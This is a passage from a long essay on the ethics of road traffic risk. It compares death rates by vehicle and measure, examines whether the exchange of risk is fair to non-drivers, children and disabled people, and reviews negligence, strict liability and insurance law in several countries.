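Cars kill so many people partly because there are so many cars. Dividing deaths by distance gives a fairer comparison between vehicles, but it is easy to get wrong. Webster and Davies rank vans as the most dangerous vehicles to other people, with 18.6 deaths per billion passenger miles, ten times their figure for cars.

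That is almost certainly a mistake. The official rates Webster and Davies reprint put deaths among van occupants at 0.6 per billion passenger miles, and there were 43 such deaths in 2019, so vans must have covered around 70 billion passenger miles. The 93 people killed in collisions with vans then come to about 1.3 per billion, a little below the 1.8 they give for cars.

The same calculation gives about 10 deaths per billion passenger miles for lorries, so lorries rather than vans seem to be the outlier. The Department for Transport's ranking for 2021 also puts lorries first, with motorcycles second. Webster and Davies put motorcycles at 7.5, so motorcyclists also endanger other people.

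Buses have a low death rate, at 1 per billion passenger miles, but only because each bus carries many people. They look far worse per vehicle mile. Both measures are valid, but they serve different purposes. A planner who wants to move a thousand people across town should use passenger miles, while vehicle miles are more useful to a pedestrian waiting to cross the road, who is concerned with the risk from each passing bus.

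### Miles, trips and people

The choice of measure matters just as much for the risks people suffer. According to the Department for Transport, 115.2 motorcyclists, 26.4 pedestrians, 23.3 cyclists and 2.7 car occupants died on British roads in 2024 for every billion miles each group travelled. Per mile, walking was therefore roughly ten times as deadly as travelling by car.

The gap between a pedestrian and a person in a car is wider than that. The pedestrian rate is based on miles walked per person, but the car rate is based on miles driven per car, and a car carries 1.65 people on average. Calculated per person, the car rate drops to about 1.6, which makes a pedestrian's risk per mile sixteen times that of a person in a car.

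The gap between cyclists and people in cars is wider when serious injuries are included. The Health Foundation puts the 2024 rate of death or serious injury per mile for cyclists at 24 times the rate for people in cars. For deaths alone, the official rates above differ by a factor of about nine.

Comparing risks per mile can mislead, because people choose between trips of different lengths, such as walking to the corner shop or driving to the supermarket. At the 2024 rates, a one-mile walk carries a 26 in a billion chance of death and a ten-mile drive about 16 in a billion, so the gap per trip is less than twofold. A 40-mile drive is more dangerous than the one-mile walk. Webster and Davies illustrate the problem with the example of the Space Shuttle, which had the lowest death rate of any form of transport per mile and the highest per trip.

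Measuring risk per hour instead of per mile also narrows the gap. Assuming people walk at 3 miles an hour and drive at 30, about 79 people die per billion hours of walking and about 49 per billion hours of driving.

Cyclists kill very few people, but they cover only about 1 per cent as many miles as motor traffic. The seven deaths in their column of the 2019 table amount to about two per billion miles cycled, which is no lower than the rate for cars.

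That figure is based on too few deaths to be reliable. From 2020 to 2024, single bicycles killed nine pedestrians and five other cyclists over 20.5 billion miles of cycling, or about 0.7 per billion. Counting the few motorists who die in collisions with bicycles would raise this rate slightly. Per mile, a cyclist probably poses well under half the danger to others that a person travelling by car does. Cyclists and car occupants differ more in the danger they face themselves.

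None of these rates directly measures group balance, but we can make a rough estimate using two imaginary people in Britain in 2019. One drives 5,000 miles a year and walks 200. The other also walks 200 miles a year but does not drive, whether because of age, disability, poverty or choice.

Cars impose 1.8 deaths per billion passenger miles, or about 3 per billion miles driven, at 1.65 people to a car. The driver therefore imposes a risk of death of about 15 in a million over 5,000 miles. She bears a risk of about 5 in a million from collisions with other vehicles while in her car, excluding crashes that involve only her car. She bears another 7 in a million on foot, at the 2019 rate of 35.4 deaths per billion miles.

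So she imposes about 15 and bears about 12. These figures are closer than one might expect from the table, because the driver is also a pedestrian.

The non-driver bears the same risk of 7 in a million when she walks. At Webster and Davies's figure of 0.3 deaths per billion miles walked, she imposes a risk of about 0.06 in a million, less than a hundredth of the risk she bears.

These are averages, and the real numbers would vary a good deal with the roads and the people. The estimate also leaves out deaths that drivers help to cause in crashes of three or more vehicles, and including them would raise the risk a driver imposes. Most non-drivers also travel by bus or as passengers in other people's cars, and some walk far more than 200 miles. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for non-drivers to impose nearly as much risk as they bear.

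### Age, sex and income

Unlike the British table, the French figures include who was presumed responsible for each crash. According to Guénivet and colleagues, 2,047 of the 3,263 people who died on the roads in metropolitan France in 2025 were presumed responsible for the crash that killed them.

The other 1,216 had not caused the crash that killed them. Of these, 30 per cent were pedestrians, 33 per cent were passengers and 36 per cent were drivers. The person responsible survived in 1,071 of these cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both people faced the same danger.

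Men cause more of the harm than women and also suffer more of it, but the gap is wider for harm caused. Men were 83 per cent of the people presumed responsible for fatal crashes and 64 per cent of the victims who were not responsible. Women therefore made up about a sixth of the people presumed responsible and more than a third of these victims.

The balance between the risk people face and the risk they impose varies with age. French adults aged 18 to 24 are 8 per cent of the population, 16 per cent of road deaths and 19 per cent of those presumed responsible for crashes. As a group, they face and impose high risks that are fairly close to balanced. People aged 75 or over are 11 per cent of the population and 11 per cent of those presumed responsible, but 16 per cent of deaths. Frailty probably explains some of this gap, since older people can die in crashes that would only bruise someone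 younger.

Children under 14 are too young to drive, so they can't impose on others the risk that drivers impose on them. Crashes killed 58 of them in metropolitan France in 2025, 12 more than the year before. Crashes also killed 133 people aged 14 to 17.

Road risk varies with income within countries as well as between them. Webster and Davies report that people in the most deprived parts of the UK are more likely to die on the roads than people in more affluent areas. This alone doesn't show that the rich endanger the poor, because poorer people drive too, and some of the difference may come from older cars or faster roads. Showing that income groups impose unequal risks on each other would require a table like the one above, with the incomes of both parties to each crash.

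### Children who are not there

In Great Britain, 64 people aged 16 or under died on the roads in 2024. They made up 4 per cent of all road deaths, though their age group is about a fifth of the population. A reader could easily conclude that British streets are safe for children and that traffic hardly imposes on them.

In 1990, Hillman, Adams and Whitelegg gave a reason to doubt this when they found that adults had withdrawn children from the streets. If a road is so dangerous that no parent lets a child cross it alone, no child will die crossing it alone, and the road will have a perfect record because people are afraid of it.

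Cyclist deaths in Great Britain rose from 100 in 2019 to 141 in 2020, as people cycled more during the pandemic. The roads had not become more dangerous to cycle on, since the distance cycled rose from 3.63 to 5.30 billion miles and the Department for Transport's death rate fell slightly, from 28 to 27 per billion miles. For children, death counts can make the roads seem to have become safer, because fewer children on the street means fewer deaths even if the danger to each child who goes out stays the same.

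Some falls in deaths do reflect a lower risk. Between 2004 and 2024, pedestrian deaths in Great Britain fell by 39 per cent while the distance people walked rose by 21 per cent, so the risk of death per mile halved for pedestrians as a whole. But those figures combine all ages, and they would look much the same if adults had walked more while children stayed at home.

A better measure for children would divide their deaths by the miles they walk or cycle without an adult. Like any casualty figure, it would still leave out harms such as a ten-year-old losing some of her freedom because other people's driving makes the road too dangerous to cross and her parents have to drive her to school.

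## Is the exchange fair to people who do not drive?

Suppose 100 people who do not drive move into the town of 1,001 drivers. Each driver imposes the same 1 in 10 million yearly chance of death on a newcomer as on anyone else, so each newcomer bears a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year. For simplicity, assume the newcomers impose no risk on anybody.

Pairwise balance now fails between every driver and every non-driver, which is about one in six pairs of residents. Group balance fails completely for non-drivers, who bear a risk and impose none. It also fails slightly for drivers, each of whom now imposes a risk of 1.1 in 10,000 but still bears only 1 in 10,000.

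Non-drivers could gain or lose overall, depending entirely on how much they benefit from other people's driving. A non-driver with forty years left to live loses just under six minutes of expected life a day, as a driver does, but she has no time saved by driving to offset the loss. A five-year-old with 75 years left loses about eleven minutes a day because she has more life to lose.

On average, the traffic kills one newcomer every hundred years and one driver every ten. If a planner only added up lives and hours, the newcomers would barely affect the result.

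### Fletcher on pedestrians and bicycles

Fletcher regards driving as reciprocal among drivers, but he also lists motoring, along with aircraft overflights, air pollution, oil spills and sonic booms, as a useful activity that imposes nonreciprocal risks on the people around it. These views are consistent because drivers endanger people who are not driving as well as one another.

Fletcher makes the point about pedestrians when he discusses *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.*, a California Supreme Court decision. In such cases, a bystander injured by a motorist sues the manufacturer, claiming that a defect in the car caused the accident. If manufacturers have to pay, they will charge more for cars, so for Fletcher the underlying issue is whether motorists as a whole should pay for harm to pedestrians. His reason for charging them is that motoring as a whole imposes a nonreciprocal risk on pedestrians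 and other bystanders.

The court stressed that bystanders cannot protect themselves against defective cars, and it counted both pedestrians and other drivers as bystanders. Fletcher finds a hint of his own theory in the decision, but the grouping is awkward for him because other drivers impose a comparable risk and pedestrians don't.

He also asks how many people must take part in an activity before its risks count as reciprocal, for example whether everyone has to engage in crop dusting or just half the community. Treating the risk as always nonreciprocal for a person who does not take part would suit the 100 newcomers, but it conflicts with the rest of his theory, in which the risk from keeping a cat can offset the risk from a neighbour's dog.

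Fletcher then asks whether a driver and a cyclist impose reciprocal risks on each other, and leaves the question open. Both use a vehicle that could hurt someone, so their risks are arguably of the same kind. They clearly differ in degree, since crashes between cars and bicycles kill cyclists and hardly ever anyone in the car. If reciprocal risks must be roughly equal in degree as well as kind, the risk a cyclist poses to a driver does not offset the risk the driver poses to the cyclist.

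His puzzle about the motorist who is hit while walking to his parked car also depends on where the community of risk ends. If it includes everyone who ever drives, the victim belongs to it, but the 100 newcomers never will. Fletcher suspected that such difficulties had helped make the rival test of reasonableness popular, since modern communities overlap and rarely have clear boundaries.

He did not conclude from this that motoring should stop, because his theory only covers who pays for the harm. Anyone who uses reciprocity to justify driving itself still has to explain why the exchange is fair to non-drivers. Defenders can say that most pedestrians also drive, that children will drive when they grow up, that non-drivers gain from deliveries, buses and ambulances, or that anyone may take up driving. These replies are stronger for some non-drivers than for others.

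### Adults who walk or cycle by choice

Many people who prefer to walk also own a car. The average British driver in the earlier estimate bore nearly as much risk as she imposed, largely because she was a pedestrian too. But the balance depends on how far a person drives, so the fact that most pedestrians drive occasionally isn't enough to make the exchange fair. On the same figures, someone who walks 200 miles a year has to drive about 3,500 miles before she imposes as much risk as she bears. If she walks 400 miles and drives only 500, she bears about nine times as much as she imposes.

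An adult who never drives may still be free to start. This freedom matters more in Hansson's version of the exchange, where people trade permissions, than in Fletcher's. The permission may be worth something to her if, for example, she might move to the country one day. But a permission she never expects to use is worth little, as with Keating's petrol tankers. Taking up driving would also be an odd way to make the exchange fair, because each mile she walked would be as dangerous as before and her neighbours would be in more danger.

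The cyclist has not waived any of her security in Fletcher's sense either, since the waiver depends on choosing an activity that endangers others. She may go out knowing that the roads are dangerous, but knowing that other people create a danger is different from agreeing to it, just as someone who goes out at night in a rough part of town has not agreed to be robbed. Nihlén Fahlquist (2009), in *Saving lives in road traffic*, contrasts child pedestrians with risk-seeking adults who choose to ride a motorcycle after thinking about the dangers. A keen cyclist may seem closer to the motorcyclist, but most cyclists who die on British roads have collided with another vehicle.

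The appeal to deliveries, buses and ambulances is more convincing, because nearly everyone uses them. But in Great Britain in 2019, collisions with a single car killed nearly three times as many pedestrians as collisions with a single bus, van or lorry. Some car trips also help people who don't drive, such as a nurse's or plumber's visit to their homes, but others, such as a drive to the gym, do not.

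This reply also compares present traffic with no traffic, but non-drivers could have the same buses and ambulances if cars drove more slowly. According to Nihlén Fahlquist, about half of Swedish drivers exceeded the speed limit, and keeping to it would have saved about 150 lives a year, out of 400 to 500 road deaths. The benefits of ambulances cannot justify the extra danger from speeding, because the ambulances would still be there if drivers kept to the limit.

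### People too poor or disabled to drive

A blind man cannot use the freedom to take up driving, so it is worth nothing to him. A woman who cannot afford a car is allowed to drive, but she cannot use that permission until she has more money. Anyone who gives this reply in her case is in effect saying that the exchange would be fair if she were richer.

Fried's risk pool makes the exchange more even for some people who do not drive. A woman who loses her sight at fifty may have driven for thirty years, and the risk she imposed then offsets some of the risk she bears later. A man who is blind from birth never drives, so counting over a longer period only makes the imbalance larger. In the imaginary town, he bears a total risk of about 8 in 1,000 over eighty years and imposes none, so no method of balancing risks over time can make the exchange even for him.

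The argument that non-drivers benefit from services that rely on motor vehicles may be strongest for disabled people. A man who depends on taxis, hospital transport and carers who arrive by car could lose more than his neighbours if the town banned motor vehicles. He may therefore gain more from traffic than he loses, but he can still complain about his share of the benefits, because he bears as much risk as drivers do, while they have both the services and the use of a car.

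Hansson's fifth rule requires the system to be equitable, which leaves room for this complaint. In traffic, his clause in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy about making up for disease and disability could require free taxis for people who can't drive, buses with ramps, or crossings that give slow walkers enough time. Longer crossing times make the street safer, while taxis and ramps only give disabled people more of the benefits. The clause does not specify how much of any measure would be enough.

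The clause also mentions only disease and disability. A woman who is too poor to drive would have to rely on the more general requirement that the system be equitable, and a higher income may help her more than a change to the roads.

Spending on road safety can make a non-driver's position worse. Nihlén Fahlquist explains that cost-benefit analyses often value safety by what people are willing to pay for it. Rich people are often willing to pay more, partly because a given sum matters less to them. An authority that used this method street by street might build a crossing in a rich area and reject one in a poor area where more people have to walk.

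Bhargava and Berkey mention that self-driving cars would let people travel by car on their own even if they cannot drive. This would make the exchange more equal, since a blind man could then benefit from a car and impose its risks on others. It would do little for poor people unless the cars were cheap.

A defender of today's traffic might instead appeal to the choice people would make before they knew whether they would be able to drive. Someone equally likely to be any of the town's 1,101 residents would have a 91 per cent chance of being a driver. She would probably accept the traffic under Harsanyi's rule, but perhaps not under Rawls's, since non-drivers are probably the worst off. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that this sort of imagined choice helps much with risks in existing societies, and a man who has been blind all his life might well share that doubt.

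### Children

Children bear the danger of traffic for years before they can impose it. In the imaginary town, a child bears a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for seventeen years, or about 17 in 10,000. She then starts to drive and endangers the next generation of children. She never imposes a matching risk on all the people who endangered her, some of whom have died by then. But if every child becomes a driver, the risks each person bears and imposes in Fried's pool roughly balance over a lifetime.

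This reply is better than it may seem, because more than 998 in every 1,000 of these children survive the traffic until they are old enough to drive. A typical child can therefore expect to receive her side of the exchange.

A girl who is killed at eight has borne the risk and died before receiving any of the benefit, whereas a man who dies in a crash at forty may have had more than twenty years of driving. He could also have given up driving if he thought the exchange a poor one, while she had no choice about entering it. The arrangement does divide risk fairly between children, since before the crash she had the same prospects as the others, but that does little to answer her complaint against adults. Keating also requires that the victim be in a position to impose a similar risk before long, and an eight-year-old has a long wait of nine years before she can drive.

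A child who will never be able to drive cannot expect to receive her side of the exchange. The imbalance of her first seventeen years will last all her life.

The other replies are little better. Children can't take up driving, because the law forbids it. Hardly any child pedestrians are also drivers, and an eight-year-old who walks to school has not waived any of her security. Children do create some risks, as in Fletcher's example of a child who might pick up a golf club and swing it. Such risks may offset those from other people's children, but they are far smaller than the risk from a car.

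Children gain from ambulances and school buses, and many gain from their parents' cars. One could therefore treat the family as the unit that imposes and bears risk, with the parents driving partly on the child's behalf. This view is somewhat plausible in the case of a boy whose parents drive him to football practice. But a boy whose family has no car faces the same traffic on foot, and it seems wrong that his claim to safety should depend on what his parents own.

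In a survey by Hokstad and Vatn (2008), cited by Nihlén Fahlquist, many respondents wanted more money spent on saving children because children are vulnerable. Hokstad and Vatn also suggest spending less on protecting deliberate traffic offenders and more on protecting "innocent" road users.

### Light cars and heavy ones

The driver of a small car already has everything that the replies offer to non-drivers. She drives, endangers other people, and is free to buy a bigger car if she can afford one. But she can still complain that drivers of heavier cars endanger her more than she endangers them.

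In collisions between large SUVs and smaller cars, the people in the smaller car have about a 30 per cent higher risk of death or serious injury, according to the University of Melbourne's *Australia’s roads are full of giant cars, and everyone pays the price*. The Conversation's *Big cars might make you feel safer* cites an American study in which an extra 500 kilograms of vehicle weight was associated with a 70 per cent higher risk of death. It also reports that SUV drivers more often steer with one hand, perhaps because they feel safer. These differences in risk are small compared with the difference between a car and a bicycle, so a theory that requires only *roughly* equal risks might ignore them.

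Douglas Husak's *Vehicles and Crashes* (2004) is one of the few works of philosophy about crashes. Nihlén Fahlquist cites it to note that more people died in car crashes in the United States in September 2001 than in that month's terrorist attacks.

In *The Morality of Motorcycling* (2014), Meshi Ori argues that if it is wrong to pose unnecessary risks to others, it is wrong to drive a car when a better alternative is readily available, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. Ori's alternative to driving alone is a motorcycle. The principle is plausible, but the example looks doubtful, at least in Britain. By Webster and Davies's figures, motorcycles are more than twice as dangerous to other people per mile as cars, even if every car carries only its driver.

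Bhargava and Berkey's argument about self-driving cars rests on a similar principle, which applies to any choice between a riskier means and a significantly safer one that is just as practical. They count even an increase of 5 or 10 per cent as significant when large populations bear the risk. If they are right, a man who buys a large SUV for trips a hatchback could handle just as well is probably acting wrongly. A farmer who needs to tow a trailer can reply that a hatchback would not do the job.

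The woman in the small car could buy an SUV too, as the man with the SUV might say, but this is how an arms race starts. White's *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* describes how drivers replaced cars with SUVs and light trucks, and then with even larger ones, partly because families thought heavy vehicles would protect them. Reciprocity between drivers gives them no reason to stop before everyone has a similar heavy vehicle. The risks between drivers would then balance again, but the street would be more dangerous for people on foot.

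The appeal to services does not help the man much either, since his SUV is of no use to the woman in the small car, unlike a lorry that stocks her local shop. White argues that no existing traffic law or institution makes drivers of heavy vehicles take account of the harm they do to others. *The Road to Transportation Justice* (2022) traces the problem in the United States to fifty years of safety regulation that focused on protecting consumers and neglected the hazards that dangerous designs pose to others.

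### Freedom from fear of traffic

A non-driver may also complain about what traffic stops her from doing. If she is too frightened to cycle, she loses some freedom even if no car ever hits her.

In *Ethics and road safety* (2019), the transport researcher Adrian Davis argues that this "freedom from" matters at least as much as the "freedom to" drive. He appeals to Kant's principle that each person must limit the use of her freedom to what is compatible with equal freedom for everyone. *Equality of restraint* (2020), a longer paper by Davis and others, takes its title from Edmund Burke, who thought that liberty needs institutions to stop one person's freedom from encroaching on another's.

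The argument is that many people respond to the danger from cars by walking and cycling less, or by keeping their children off the street, so they restrain themselves while drivers keep their freedom.

Cycling in Great Britain fell by about three quarters between 1949 and 2019, according to *Equality of restraint*. Fear of traffic cannot explain all of the decline, since cars are also faster, drier and better for long trips. The evidence about children is more direct, because motor traffic was parents' main concern in British surveys about travel to school. Many parents respond by driving their children, which makes the streets more dangerous for the children who still walk.

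Nihlén Fahlquist suggests that vulnerable people may have a right to move around outside that does not correspond to a right to drive. They have to use the roads every day, and they sometimes have little influence over how those roads are built. If they have such a right, the exchange is flawed because it treats safety on foot and the use of a car as goods that people may trade on equal terms. A woman who already has a right to walk safely to the shops need not give it up in return for permission to drive.

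A right to be free from fear is hard to defend, because some people are terrified of traffic that is hardly dangerous. If their fear gave them a claim against every driver, each of them could veto traffic. Danger would be a better basis for the right, with fear counting only when it is reasonable. *Equality of restraint* comes close to this when it follows Jacobsen, Ragland and Komanoff in defining road safety as the absence of danger rather than the absence of injuries.

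A driver could also appeal to Kant's principle, since he only wants a freedom that others may have too. But the two freedoms do not interfere with each other equally. A busy road can keep a child indoors for years, while a child crossing the road delays a driver for a few seconds.

Non-drivers often seem to accept the exchange. In a survey by researchers at UWE Bristol, even people who did not drive applied different standards when the questions were about driving, and they tended to answer as drivers did. Davis, who worked on the study, suggests that people who have only known a world where motorists come first may think that is how things should be. Some may have decided that traffic is worth the danger. Either way, their tolerance is weak evidence that the exchange is fair, especially to children.

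Freedom from danger does not require a ban on cars. British governments funded cycle lanes, wider pavements and 20 mph limits during the pandemic, and *Equality of restraint* points out that they could have done so earlier. Drivers would benefit from such measures too, because they also suffer from traffic. The Dutch have not had to give up driving, but they make over a quarter of their trips by bicycle, and the paper reports that their cyclists have a lower death rate per kilometre than cyclists elsewhere in Europe or in the United States.

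## Can liability and insurance repair an unequal exchange?

A town that keeps its cars could still make drivers pay the people they injure, which would give non-drivers something in return for the risk they bear. Fletcher thought motorists as a group should pay for harm to pedestrians, and he read *Elmore v. American Motors* that way.

Whether a careful driver has to pay for an injury he causes depends on the country. *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* (Sanders, Kugler and colleagues, 2014) describes a careful driver, Blair, whose well-kept pickup truck hits a small spike in the road. The spike bursts a tyre, and the truck runs off the road and hits a cyclist. The cyclist recovers, but his medical bills come to about $15,000.

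### Negligence and "common usage"

In the United States, the cyclist would normally have no claim against Blair, because liability usually requires negligence and Blair did nothing careless. American law students learn this rule from *Brown v. Kendall*, an 1850 Massachusetts case in which a man separating two fighting dogs with a stick hit a bystander in the eye. The court held that the bystander had to prove intent or fault.

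"Abnormally dangerous" activities are an exception and are subject to strict liability. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an activity belongs in this category if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not "one of common usage". Driving clearly fails the second condition, because few activities are more common. It might also fail the first, since much of the danger on the road comes from carelessness.

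Common usage is a rough sign of reciprocity, because if nearly everyone does something, most of its victims probably do it too. But the test depends on how many people drive, not on whether the victim does. In the imaginary town, 91 per cent of residents drive, so the 100 newcomers have no claim against a careful driver, even though they take no part in the exchange that is supposed to justify denying them one.

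A comment in the Restatement adds that the public tends to accept "familiar and traditional risks" and to fear new ones. Familiarity is different from reciprocity. A woman who has never driven is as familiar with traffic as her neighbours are, but that familiarity gives her nothing in return for the risk she bears.

The legal economist Shavell (2024) calls the requirement a serious mistake because it exempts every common dangerous activity from strict liability. It also fits poorly with the rest of the law. Simons (2009) notes in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability* that the same chapter of the Restatement imposes strict liability for wild animals. If a man's pet leopard escapes and mauls a pedestrian, he must pay however careful he was, but if he hits the pedestrian with his car, he pays only if he was careless.

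### Germany, the Netherlands and France

According to Shavell (2018), the United States is the only country that limits strict liability to uncommon activities. Germany, the Netherlands and France all make it much easier for an injured pedestrian or cyclist to recover damages.

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle must pay for injuries that its operation causes, even if nobody was careless. The main defence is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event, such as a natural disaster. A pedestrian's own carelessness can reduce her damages, sometimes to nothing. But under section 828 of the Civil Code, children under ten are not responsible for accidents with motor vehicles unless they cause them deliberately, so a seven-year-old who runs into the road without looking can still recover full damages.

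Under section 17 of the German Road Traffic Act, one vehicle keeper owes another nothing if the accident was unavoidable despite every care. A keeper cannot use this defence against a pedestrian. This distinction is close to Fletcher's between reciprocal and nonreciprocal risks.

Under Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, the owner or keeper of a moving motor vehicle must compensate people outside it for an accident, unless the accident was due to force majeure. The Dutch Supreme Court has added that victims under 14 recover full damages, and older victims recover at least half, unless they acted deliberately or with recklessness close to intent.

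France's law of 5 July 1985 (the *loi Badinter*) goes further and removes the defence of force majeure. Pedestrians, cyclists and passengers receive compensation for bodily injury unless their own inexcusable fault was the only cause of the accident. Victims who are under 16, over 70 or severely disabled receive it even then, unless they deliberately sought the injury. A driver's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation she receives.

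The cyclist whom Blair hit could probably recover his $15,000 in all three countries, since a burst tyre is unlikely to count as force majeure. The French law is especially generous to children and disabled people, who include many of the non-drivers who gain least from permission to drive. It has no special rule for people too poor to drive, but they benefit from its general protection for anyone on foot.

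### Keating on sharing the cost

Keating argues that those who benefit from a risky activity should also bear the cost of its accidents, including accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. This principle would require Blair, or at least drivers as a group, to pay. On this view, Blair did nothing wrong by driving, but it would be unfair to make the cyclist bear the whole cost.

Keating applies the principle even between drivers. He grants that their risks are roughly reciprocal, but says the harms are not. When neighbours burn weeds, each is annoyed by the others' smoke but can expect to make some before long, so the harm evens out. Serious crashes are too rare for that, so a few drivers lose a leg while most never have a serious crash.

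Fletcher doubted that careful drivers would gain anything by compensating each other, and Keating agrees that they wouldn't if nobody could buy insurance. The loss would fall on one unlucky person either way, and negligence is probably cheaper to run. But insurance can spread the loss over everyone who drives. Suppose careful drivers in the imaginary town injure ten people a year, each with bills of $15,000. Under negligence, those ten people bear $15,000 each, while under strict liability with insurance, the 1,001 drivers pay about $150 each.

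The victims could also insure themselves. Keating thinks this can be just as fair between drivers, because the same people would pay the premiums, whether as possible victims or as possible injurers. Some American states have "no-fault" schemes of this kind, in which drivers claim on their own insurance. But if non-drivers insure themselves, the cost of driving falls on other people who don't drive. A pedestrian's health insurance may pay for her broken leg, but it doesn't make the exchange with drivers fairer.

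Strict liability may also reduce the number of accidents. A negligence rule gives drivers a reason to drive carefully, but not to drive less. Someone who drives 20,000 careful miles a year endangers pedestrians about four times as much as someone who drives 5,000, yet under negligence neither has to compensate a pedestrian they injure despite taking care. If drivers had to pay for accidents that were nobody's fault, and insurers charged by the mile, each trip would cost more and drivers would have a reason to make fewer of them.

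Critics object that it is wrong to charge a person who did nothing wrong. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes compared it to making a man insure his neighbour against lightning. But Blair, unlike that man, created a risk by choosing to drive, and expected to gain from driving.

Keating doubts that strict liability can work on the roads, because it is often hard to say who injured whom without asking who was at fault. This is a real problem when two cars collide at a junction, but much less serious when a car hits a pedestrian. The European laws largely avoid it by making the vehicle's keeper or insurer pay.

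### What compulsory insurance leaves out

A claim for damages is worth little if the driver has no money. European Union law therefore requires motorists to carry liability insurance, and member states must have a body that compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. Nearly every American state also requires some form of cover.

However, liability insurance pays only what the driver owes. If Blair owes the cyclist nothing because he was careful, his insurer owes nothing either. Compulsory insurance can make a negligence claim easier to collect, but it does not give the victim of a careful driver a claim.

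The legal minimum for insurance may also be far too low. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006), in *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, imagine three twenty-year-olds who go blind, Amy and Bill in crashes that were another driver's fault and Carol from disease. Amy recovers a large sum. Bill gets much less because his injurer has only the minimum insurance and no other assets. Carol may have to rely on a small disability benefit.

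Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann want equal compensation for Amy, Bill and Carol, because each suffered the same loss through no fault of their own. Carol has a good claim to help, but not from drivers. A tax-funded scheme could treat the three alike, but non-drivers would then help pay for the harm that driving does. If the aim is to repair the exchange on the road, drivers should fund Amy's and Bill's share.

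Insurance does make things fairer between drivers. In another of Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann's examples, David speeds once and blinds Amy, while Ed speeds every day and never hits anyone. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* cites a 1970 American government study in which "good" drivers, with no accident in five years, made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. If even good drivers err that often, luck plays a large part in who causes a crash. The study also suggests that a driver with no proven fault has not always been careful.

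### The conscientious driver

Philosophers who write about self-defence have a more extreme version of Blair's case. Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, discusses Jeff McMahan's example of a woman who keeps her car in good order and always drives carefully. She is driving to the cinema when the car veers out of control towards a pedestrian. He has a grenade and can save himself only by blowing up the car with her in it.

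McMahan and Michael Otsuka think he may do so. She is not to blame, but she chose an activity that she knew carried a tiny risk of killing someone. They think that if one of the two has to die, it is fairer for her to bear the result of her choice than for him to bear it. They contrast her with a man who flips a light switch at home and, by a freak coincidence, sets off a deadly flash in his neighbour's house. He could not have foreseen any danger, so he is not liable in the same way.

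If the driver must give up her life in the grenade case, it seems to follow that she should at least pay the hospital bill in an ordinary accident. But one can believe she should pay the bill without believing she must give up her life, because insurance can spread the bill across thousands of drivers, while her death would fall on her alone.

Burri accepts that the driver differs from the man at the light switch, because she may drive only if she observes duties of care, such as maintaining her car. But Burri denies that a voluntary choice is enough to make someone liable. It must also be independently reasonable to attach liability to the choice, and the person must have known about the liability beforehand and had fair opportunities to choose otherwise.

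This is a good objection to killing the driver, who could hardly have known that by driving to the cinema she might lose her right not to be killed. It is a weaker objection to compulsory insurance, because drivers know the price before they set out. The demand for fair opportunities still matters, though. A cleaner who works nights in a town with no night bus has little choice about driving, and a flat premium takes a larger share of her income than of a banker's. That may be a reason to subsidise her premium, but it is not a reason to make a pedestrian she injures pay for the harm.

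### What ordinary people think

Sanders and colleagues tested whether people share Fletcher's and Keating's intuitions. In one experiment, 198 people read two versions of a story in which a man accidentally hit a cyclist despite taking every precaution. When he was in a truck, 58 per cent made him pay at least part of the bills, compared with 45 per cent when he was on a bicycle and the risk was reciprocal.

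Another experiment gave each of 235 people one of four accident stories. In the new one, a railway tank car leaks a toxic chemical because of a hidden valve defect, and the fumes put a man who lives nearby in hospital. About half the participants gave their own opinion. The others imagined themselves as jurors and read that American courts use a negligence standard in such cases. The table shows how many awarded full or partial damages, with the average share of the bills awarded in brackets.

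| Accident | Own opinion | As jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist hits cyclist | 46% (26%) | 7% (1%) |
| Private truck hits cyclist | 58% (35%) | 13% (4%) |
| Company truck hits cyclist | 43% (37%) | 17% (7%) |
| Railway chemical spill | 83% (71%) | 44% (36%) |

Many people would therefore make a careful person pay something, although most drop the idea once they hear the legal rule, except in the case of the chemical spill. Some participants suspected the railway of carelessness despite the story, but 30 per cent of the mock jurors who thought it completely innocent still awarded damages.

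The evidence for reciprocity is weaker than it looks. The differences between the bicycle and truck stories were not statistically significant in this last experiment, though they were in the earlier experiment and in a repeat of that one with 256 people. The chemical spill also involves a company, a frightening substance and a man in his own home, so it differs from the bicycle crash in too many ways to show that reciprocity is the reason.

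Most people who said the innocent cyclist should pay chose to split the cost between the two sides. American tort law has no way to split it when neither side was at fault. Sanders and colleagues point out that such answers fit an insurance scheme better than a lawsuit. Keating would expect roughly this between people who impose similar risks on each other.

### What money cannot repair

In all these stories the victim survives. Keating recognises that his case for sharing costs is weaker when the victim dies. In *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*, he argues that damages are supposed to put the victim in the position she would have been in without the injury, which no sum of money can do for someone who has died.

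American courts generally don't award damages for the value of a victim's life to the victim. Relatives can recover for what they have lost, such as the victim's income. As a result, damages are lower for a death than for a serious injury. Keating cites figures from New York City for 1984 to 1993, when the average jury verdict was over $1 million for a death and over $3 million for an injury. The problem is worse for children, who rarely support anyone. Even a generous payment to the parents of an eight-year-old killed on her way to school does not compensate the child.

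One could reply that compensation only has to make the exchange fair before anyone is harmed. A non-driver might accept a small risk of death in return for good injury cover and support for her family if she dies. This is a reasonable bargain for some adults, especially those with children to support. It is less attractive to someone with no dependants, and an eight-year-old is too young to agree to it.

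Keating concludes that the law should put more effort into preventing deaths. He doesn't think safety measures should have to save more money than they cost. He looks instead to two stricter standards in American regulation, which Leslie Kendrick describes in a review for Jotwell. A "safe-level" standard requires reducing a risk until no significant chance of devastating injury remains. A "feasibility" standard requires reducing it as far as possible without ending the activity.

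A safe-level standard might keep most cars out of streets where children play. A feasibility standard would let people drive there, but only at the slowest speed that still made driving useful. Under a feasibility standard, a town could adopt a 20 mph limit even if the time drivers lost was worth more, in money, than the injuries it prevented.

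## Did the public ever accept the risk of traffic?

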